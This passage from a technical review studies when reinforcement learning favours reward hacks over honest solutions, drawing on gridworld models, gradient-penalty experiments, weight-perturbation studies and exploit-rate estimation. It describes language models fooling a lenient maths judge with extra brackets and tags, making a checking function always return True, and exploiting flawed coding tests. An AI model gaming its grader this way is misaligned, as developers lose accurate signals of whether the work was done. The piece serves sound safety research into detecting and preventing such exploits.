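These states may matter because they make the missing behaviour easy to discover. A mouse that only moves up and left ends up in the corner beside the cheese, where one accidental step in a new direction earns the reward. The removed states were only about 20 of the 14,520, so removing them hardly changed the regret of any policy. Yet it cut the odds of reaching phase 3 about fivefold (95% interval roughly 2 to 12). Prior volume can't easily explain this drop, because it doesn't depend on the training episodes.

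The follow-up also found that the LLC kept falling during phase 3, although the policy stayed almost the same. One behaviour can therefore have different LLC values depending on how the network implements it, so the LLC of a newly trained exploit may overstate the complexity of its simplest implementation.

### Where exploits fit in the formula

A policy that sends the mouse to the corner is simple but has higher regret than one that sends it to the cheese. If training stops while it still favours the corner policy, the result is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward favours the right one. More training can fix this.

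The reverse happens when an exploit scores higher than the honest solution. Regret measures only the reward that the program gives out, so the exploit has lower regret and the honest solution counts as the flawed policy. The formula therefore eventually favours the exploit. The table shows what the formula predicts for each combination of score and complexity.

| Exploit compared with honest solution | Favoured with few episodes | Favoured with many episodes |
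|---|---|---|
| Scores higher, simpler | Exploit | Exploit |
| Scores higher, more complex | Honest solution | Exploit |
| Scores the same, simpler | Exploit | Exploit |
| Scores the same, more complex | Honest solution | Honest solution |
| Scores lower, simpler | Exploit | Honest solution |

For example, suppose the honest solution has an LLC of 126, the exploit has an LLC of 329, and the exploit's average reward is 0.05 higher. The posterior then favours the honest solution for about the first 43,000 episodes and the exploit after that, so a developer who tested the policy early would see no sign of the exploit.

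The formula has conditions that matter more for exploits than for mice. It assumes that no episode's return can exceed the best policy's average return from the same starting state. This holds when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent a best policy, but a noisy grader that sometimes gives too much reward could violate the assumption. If the exploit has the lowest regret, the intended solution is only a local minimum, where the formula also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates. Elliott and colleagues say that researchers must check this condition for each such minimum.

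The reward itself may also become flawed. A reward model is a network that learns to predict human preferences and then supplies the reward for training. It might learn that people prefer longer answers instead of learning what makes an answer good, because the length rule is simpler and fits the data about as well. The policy then learns to exploit this mistake.

### The argument that exploits are sharp

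Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits often sit at sharp optima, where a small change in the parameters makes the reward collapse. They therefore penalise the size of the gradient during training, which steers the policy towards flatter regions. If exploits are often simple, we might expect them to sit in broad regions of parameter space instead.

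Their argument links the flatness of an optimum to the accuracy of the reward:

1. Penalising the size, or norm, of the gradient favours optima where small changes to the parameters barely reduce the reward.
2. At such an optimum, the policy is unlikely to produce two similar actions that get very different rewards.
3. If the true quality of an action changes only gradually from one action to a similar one, two similar actions with very different rewards show that the reward is wrong about at least one of them. Avoiding such pairs therefore avoids one kind of error.

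The last step comes with a lower bound. Let P be the probability that two actions drawn from the policy are within a distance δ of each other but have rewards that differ by more than K. Suppose the true rewards of actions this close can differ by at most Lδ, which is less than K. Then

$$\text{extra error} \ge 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one action. The error is the loss from using the flawed reward to predict preferences, in excess of the loss from using the true one. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the extra error is at least 0.013. If such pairs never occur, the bound is zero, but the reward can still be wrong in other ways.

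In the clearest test, the policies were language models trained to solve school maths problems, and another model judged their answers. The judge was given the correct answer but was easy to fool. The usual penalty keeps a policy close to the model it started from. Without any penalty, the smaller policy learned to add many brackets and made-up formatting tags, which raised its score from the judge while its true accuracy fell. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

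| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Usual penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty also helped when the reward came from a model of human preferences. A separate judge preferred the answers of a three-billion-parameter policy to reference answers 59.2% of the time when the policy was trained with the gradient penalty, compared with 52.8% with the usual penalty and 44.2% with none. When a fixed program rewarded both correct answers and correct formatting, the smaller maths model got 56.2% of test problems right with the gradient penalty and 52.1% without it, but followed the format slightly less well with the penalty.

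These results show that the penalty reduces the harm from at least some exploits, but they are weaker evidence that those exploits were sharp. Ackermann and colleagues report that the gradient norm rose as the maths model began to fool the judge, but the norm rises whenever a behaviour with higher reward takes over. In the toy model with two behaviours, the gradient is about 25 times larger when the policy is evenly split between them than when it chooses the new behaviour 1% of the time, whether the new behaviour is an exploit or an honest solution.

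A separate experiment on summarising online posts provides more direct evidence. The researchers measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the parameters. Within each stage of training, sharpness and the reward model's errors both fell as the gradient norm declined.

The researchers admit several gaps in the theory. The proof assumes continuous actions with bell-shaped random noise, while language models choose discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of distance between actions under which true quality changes gradually, but in maths, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. An optimum can also be both flat and wrong, in which case the penalty could even cause reward hacking, though the researchers did not see this in their experiments.

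Some exploits are flat, though. Once a policy has made the checking function always return True, as in *Countdown-Code*, every answer gets full reward, so there is no sharp drop for the penalty to steer the policy away from. By contrast, a trick that fools a judge with an odd string of brackets may fail if a few of the brackets are missing.

### Sharp and simple at once

The LLC and sharpness measure different things, so an exploit can be both simpler and sharper than the honest solution. If moving a distance x in any of k sensitive directions lowers the reward by ax², and moving in any other direction doesn't change it, then the LLC is k/2, whatever the value of a. Increasing a makes the optimum sharper but no more complex, as measured by the LLC.

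For example, say that an exploit has 10 sensitive directions with a = 10,000, while an honest solution has 100 with a = 1. The exploit is 10,000 times as sharp, but its LLC is 5 and the honest solution's is 50. If both have the same score and the prior is a standard bell curve centred on each solution, the weight of each one is

$$(1 + 2na)^{-k/2}$$

At n = 1,000, the exploit has almost 129 orders of magnitude more weight than the honest solution. Random sampling would favour the exploit, but a penalty on sharpness would favour the honest solution.

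This would reconcile the two views, but someone would have to measure both quantities on the same pair of policies. The cheese gridworld is small enough for this. A researcher could plant one flaw that gives reward only for an exact sequence of moves, and another that gives reward for almost any moves after the mouse reaches a certain square. For each flaw, they would measure the LLC and sharpness of exploits and honest solutions under the same flawed reward, then train many policies with and without the gradient penalty.

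If Ackermann and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the penalty should reduce the exploit that needs an exact sequence much more than the one that works with almost any behaviour. To check whether exploration explains the effect, the researcher could also start some runs from policies that already use each exploit occasionally. If the penalty matters only when the policy has to discover the exploit itself, it probably works by changing what the policy tries, and the sharpness of the optimum may matter little.

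## Starting from a pretrained language model

The gridworld policies all started from random weights. Language models that cheat on coding tasks have already been pretrained to predict huge amounts of text when reinforcement learning starts. We can learn very little about them from a prior over untrained weights, because a random draw from that prior almost never gives a network that can write a sentence, let alone one that solves a programming problem or rewrites the program that checks the answer.

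In principle, Bayes' rule can account for pretraining, because the posterior from one set of data can serve as the prior for the next. The odds we want are then the ratio of exploiting to honest networks among random networks that already fit the pretraining data. Nobody can sample from that distribution, so researchers can instead add random noise to the pretrained weights and see what the altered copies do, or measure how often the pretrained model already produces the exploit.

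### Random changes to the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define a model's solution density as

$$\delta(m) = P_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\,s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\big]$$

Here θ is the pretrained weights, s is the score on some task, and ε is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.005 added to every weight. δ(m) is the chance that adding this noise raises the score by at least m. δ(m) rose steadily with model size in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

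In the larger models, improvements were common enough to find by guessing. The researchers sampled several thousand altered copies of a model, kept the best 50 and let them vote on each answer. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although much of its performance came from the voting, which also helped the standard methods. Guessing without pretraining scored close to zero at every model size.

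A higher score need not mean better reasoning. For a three-billion-parameter model on 1,319 school maths problems, Gan and Isola separated the gains by cause. The vote fixed the format of answers that were already right on 19.0% of the problems, and solved a further 12.3% that the original model had got wrong. A researcher could separate exploits from honest improvements in much the same way:

1. Choose a task whose grader has a known flaw, and write a second grader without the flaw.
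2. Draw thousands of altered copies and score each one, without voting, on both graders.
3. Keep the copies whose score from the flawed grader rises by at least m.
4. Count a copy as honest if its score from the sound grader rises by about as much, as an exploit if that score doesn't rise, and as something else otherwise.

The training count would come from many reinforcement learning runs that start at the same pretrained weights and differ only in the order of the problems and the attempts the model samples. Suppose 5,000 copies include 20 exploits and 380 honest improvements, while 100 training runs end in 30 exploits and 70 honest solutions. Training has then multiplied the odds of an exploit over an honest solution by about 8, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 15. This would directly answer the original question for one pretrained model, with a new prior in place of the old one. Gan and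 Isola planted no flaw for models to exploit, so their densities can't answer it.

If σ is too small, every copy behaves like the original, and if it is too large, every copy is broken. With a sensible value of 0.005 and a model with three billion weights, nearly every draw lies about 274 units from the starting point (0.005 times the square root of three billion), but it typically moves only about 0.005 units along any particular direction. If training reaches an exploit by moving one unit in one specific direction, a random draw would have to land 200 standard deviations out in that direction to match it, so random draws can find an exploit only if a great many different changes produce it.

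### Does averaging over nearby weights discourage exploits?

Evolution strategies use the same kind of noise to train a model without computing gradients. In each round, the program draws N noise vectors ε_n, scores the altered copies, rescales the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and moves the weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n\,\epsilon_n$$

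where z_n is the rescaled score and α is the step size. This climbs the average score over a cloud of nearby weights instead of the score at a single point.

The averaging might discourage exploits if they stop working when the weights change slightly, as the claim that exploits sit at sharp optima would suggest. Suppose the reward falls off as a bell curve of width w in each of k sensitive directions. Averaging over noise of width σ multiplies the peak reward by

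$$\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{k/2}$$

With ten sensitive directions, a solution as narrow as the noise keeps 3% of its peak reward, while one ten times as wide keeps 95%.

But under this formula, a narrow honest solution loses just as much as a narrow exploit. Whether something counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted, so there is no obvious reason for exploits to share a shape in parameter space. With very small σ, the method also estimates the same gradient as ordinary reinforcement learning. A single high-scoring copy can also dominate an update. If one copy out of 1,000 finds an exploit and gets a reward of 100 while the rest get 1, its rescaled score is 31.6 and theirs are −0.03, so nearly the whole step goes towards the exploit.

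There is some evidence for the optimistic view. Qiu and colleagues (2025), whose work on evolution strategies Gan and Isola cite, rewarded a language model only for being brief. Reinforcement learning tended to produce very short replies that didn't answer the question, and evolution strategies produced far fewer of them. However, evolution strategies tested altered copies of the model that always gave their single most likely answer, while reinforcement learning samples its answers at random, so the two methods may have tried different replies. A more informative experiment would add increasing noise to the parameters of trained exploits and trained honest solutions, and measure how fast the reward of each falls.

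### How often the model already cheats

Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model tries, so how often it cheats before training is a natural predictor of how often it will cheat afterward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this predictor with planted keywords. Prime Intellect sells AI training infrastructure, and the post also promotes its hosted training service.

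The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for 100 steps. Part of the reward came from the task in the prompt, and part came from a hidden rule that gave points for including a particular word. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different hidden word in each run. The last column, calculated for this report, is the total gain in log-odds divided by the number of steps.

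| Hidden word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% | Log-odds gained per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

The starting frequency predicted the order perfectly. It also affected the rate of growth, since the rarest word gained log-odds about a quarter as fast as the more common ones. The toy model of competing behaviours in the previous section has the same feature.

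Prime Intellect's data are too limited to support its conclusion that training can find any hack, however rare, given enough time. The six frequencies exactly match 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 hits in 640 responses. If that was the sample, the true starting rate for "Tuesday" could be from about 0.004% to 0.9%. At the measured rate, 18% of batches of 128 responses would contain the word before any training. A hack with a starting rate of one in a billion would appear in about one batch in eight million, so no run of this length could test whether training would find it.

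Besides starting frequency, the way the visible task is scored affects how quickly the model learns the exploit. In other runs, the hidden word was "silver", and the visible task was to write a short text that met up to nine rules. The researchers kept the prompts the same and changed how they scored the rules. The word reached 50% after 38 steps when a response had to meet every rule to score at all, but only after 77 when the score was the average over seven rules. When the model can't improve on the visible task, only the hidden word separates better responses from worse ones.

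Instructions could also backfire. Telling the model not to write about metals brought "silver" forward from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 in a three-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect reports one figure for each condition and no spread between runs, so small differences may be noise.

These experiments are related to the original question but don't answer it. The word earns extra reward even if the model does the visible task perfectly, so this is an advantage case. The results show how quickly training finds a behaviour that earns more reward, but not which of two equally good solutions it is more likely to find.

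### Estimating rates too low to observe

If a model exploits a flaw once in a billion attempts, counting is hopeless. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried importance sampling, the technique that Scherlis and Belrose used to look more often in flat directions. Here it means starting the model on lines of reasoning that tend to lead to exploits, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to reason that way by itself. In slightly simplified form, the estimate is

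$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here y_i is the opening of the reasoning, p is its probability under the model being tested, and q is its probability under whatever generated it. E_i is 1 if the finished answer exploits the flaw and 0 otherwise.

The openings need to be effective and natural for the model. To get them, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits with no reasoning attached, then let it reason its way to new ones. They used these openings on a second copy at several points while it learned to exploit flaws in coding tests. They trained this second copy on 14 kinds of exploit and tested it on ten others.

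| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Rate measured by counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were far too low, and the last one is impossible, which shows how noisy the method is. The early estimates were low because the researchers' openings covered only deliberate exploits, while the model at first often found exploits by accident. At step 15, 62.5% of the actual exploits came from reasoning without any word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at step 44.

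Errors this large could easily mislead a developer. In a run of ten million attempts, the estimate for step 1 implies that the exploit will probably never occur, while the measured rate implies that it will occur about 2,900 times.

The trend in the estimates did better. From the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the six cases in which an exploit later passed a rate of 10% from the ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, and EleutherAI considers the prediction task too easy. With openings written by a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same method did no better than chance. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the exploits come from examples, so these results don't show how well the trend would predict exploits that a model has to discover by reinforcement learning.

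### Why an output probability is not a volume

The starting rate can't be treated as the same kind of prior as a volume, because it describes the random outputs of one network, while a volume describes how many networks behave in a certain way. Suppose altered copies of a pretrained model cheat in 1% of attempts on average. Every copy might cheat 1% of the time, or one copy in a hundred might always cheat while the rest never do. The volume of networks that mostly cheat is zero in the first case and 1% in the second.

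The average cheating rate limits how many copies can cheat often. If it is 1%, at most 2% of the copies can cheat more than half the time, because more than that would push the average above 1%. There may also be no such copies, since an average of 1% is possible if every copy cheats 1% of the time.

Each quantity also matters to a different training method. Reinforcement learning would sample an exploit with a 1% output rate several times in a batch of a few hundred attempts. An evolution strategy that uses only each copy's most likely answer would encounter the exploit only if some random change made it the most likely answer. Training the same model with each method on the same flawed grader could therefore show which quantity better predicts the exploits each method finds.

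### From a starting rate to a final one

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* splits the outcome of training into an implicit prior over patterns of thought and the selection that acts on them, much as Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the selection part exact with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. If T is the average level of a trait in the model's responses, one update changes it by

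$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here s is the amount of the trait in a response, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance measures how much the update favours responses with more of the trait. The other term accounts for changes in the s of the response itself.

Take a model that gives only two responses, an exploit (s = 1) with probability 10% and an honest answer (s = 0) with probability 90%. One update raises the exploit to 12%, so ω is 1.2 for the exploit and 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978, for the honest answer. The average of ω is 1, as it always is. The covariance is the average of ω times s, minus the average of ω times the average of s:

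$$(0.1 \times 1.2 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.978 \times 0) - 1 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

An exploit remains an exploit whichever version of the model writes it, so Δs is zero and the total change is 2 percentage points.

Now suppose s comes from a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and the update also raises the detector's reading for the exploit from 1 to 1.1. The other term then adds 0.1 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.012, although the model's behaviour has changed no more than before.

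The exploit-to-honest odds rise by a factor of 1.2/0.978, or 1.23. If this factor held for 20 updates, the odds would grow 60-fold and the exploit's share would reach 87%. Adding up the logarithms of these factors over a whole run gives a quantity that resembles the log-odds gap, but it starts from the model's own output odds instead of the odds among random networks.

The factor rarely stays the same, and the equation doesn't predict its next value. The equation holds for any update, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for past changes. It also assumes that training never creates a response the model previously had no chance of giving. Language models give every possible text a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit is whether the response ever comes up in training.

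One of their experiments bears more directly on exploits. A model with 0.5 billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right 25% of the time or less, or when there were none, wrong hints had almost no effect. The accumulated Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

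Following hints that are right half the time earns only half the possible reward, which is less than these models would have earned by doing the arithmetic. They presumably learned the shortcut because it scored higher than their own early attempts. This result measures how often training finds a labelled shortcut, but it comes from only three runs per condition, and there is no matching count for random copies.

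### Many environments at once

Developers train language models on many tasks together, which could favour exploits that work on all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model of reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that. In the toy model, each attempt uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to the task. Both improve with practice, and part of what the model learns in one environment carries over to others.

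In the simulations, adding more environments could offset making reward-seeking rarer at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes was nearly straight on a log-log plot, so the number of environments needed roughly follows a power law. This offset requires that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in one way never helps with the other way, which its author calls unrealistic. One commenter objects that the model ignores how hard each skill is to learn.

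Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups.

The toy model of reward-seeking is not directly about exploits, because a reward-seeker can still do exactly what the designer wants. But random sampling makes a similar prediction about the number of environments, with a different shape. Suppose a random network has a one in ten chance of having a trick that passes any given environment, independently for each one, and a one in a million chance of having a general strategy that passes them all. Among random networks that pass six environments, the two kinds are equally common, and with more environments the general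 strategy is more common. If the general strategy's probability were one in a trillion instead, the two kinds would be equally common at 12 environments, only twice as many.

Under a power law, the number of environments needed would grow much faster. If it rose with the square root of rarity, for example, a strategy a million times rarer would need 1,000 times as many. Measuring the crossover point at several starting rates could therefore help show whether training follows volume. But the toy model's starting probability is an output rate, so the experiment would also have to measure how common each strategy is among random copies of the model.
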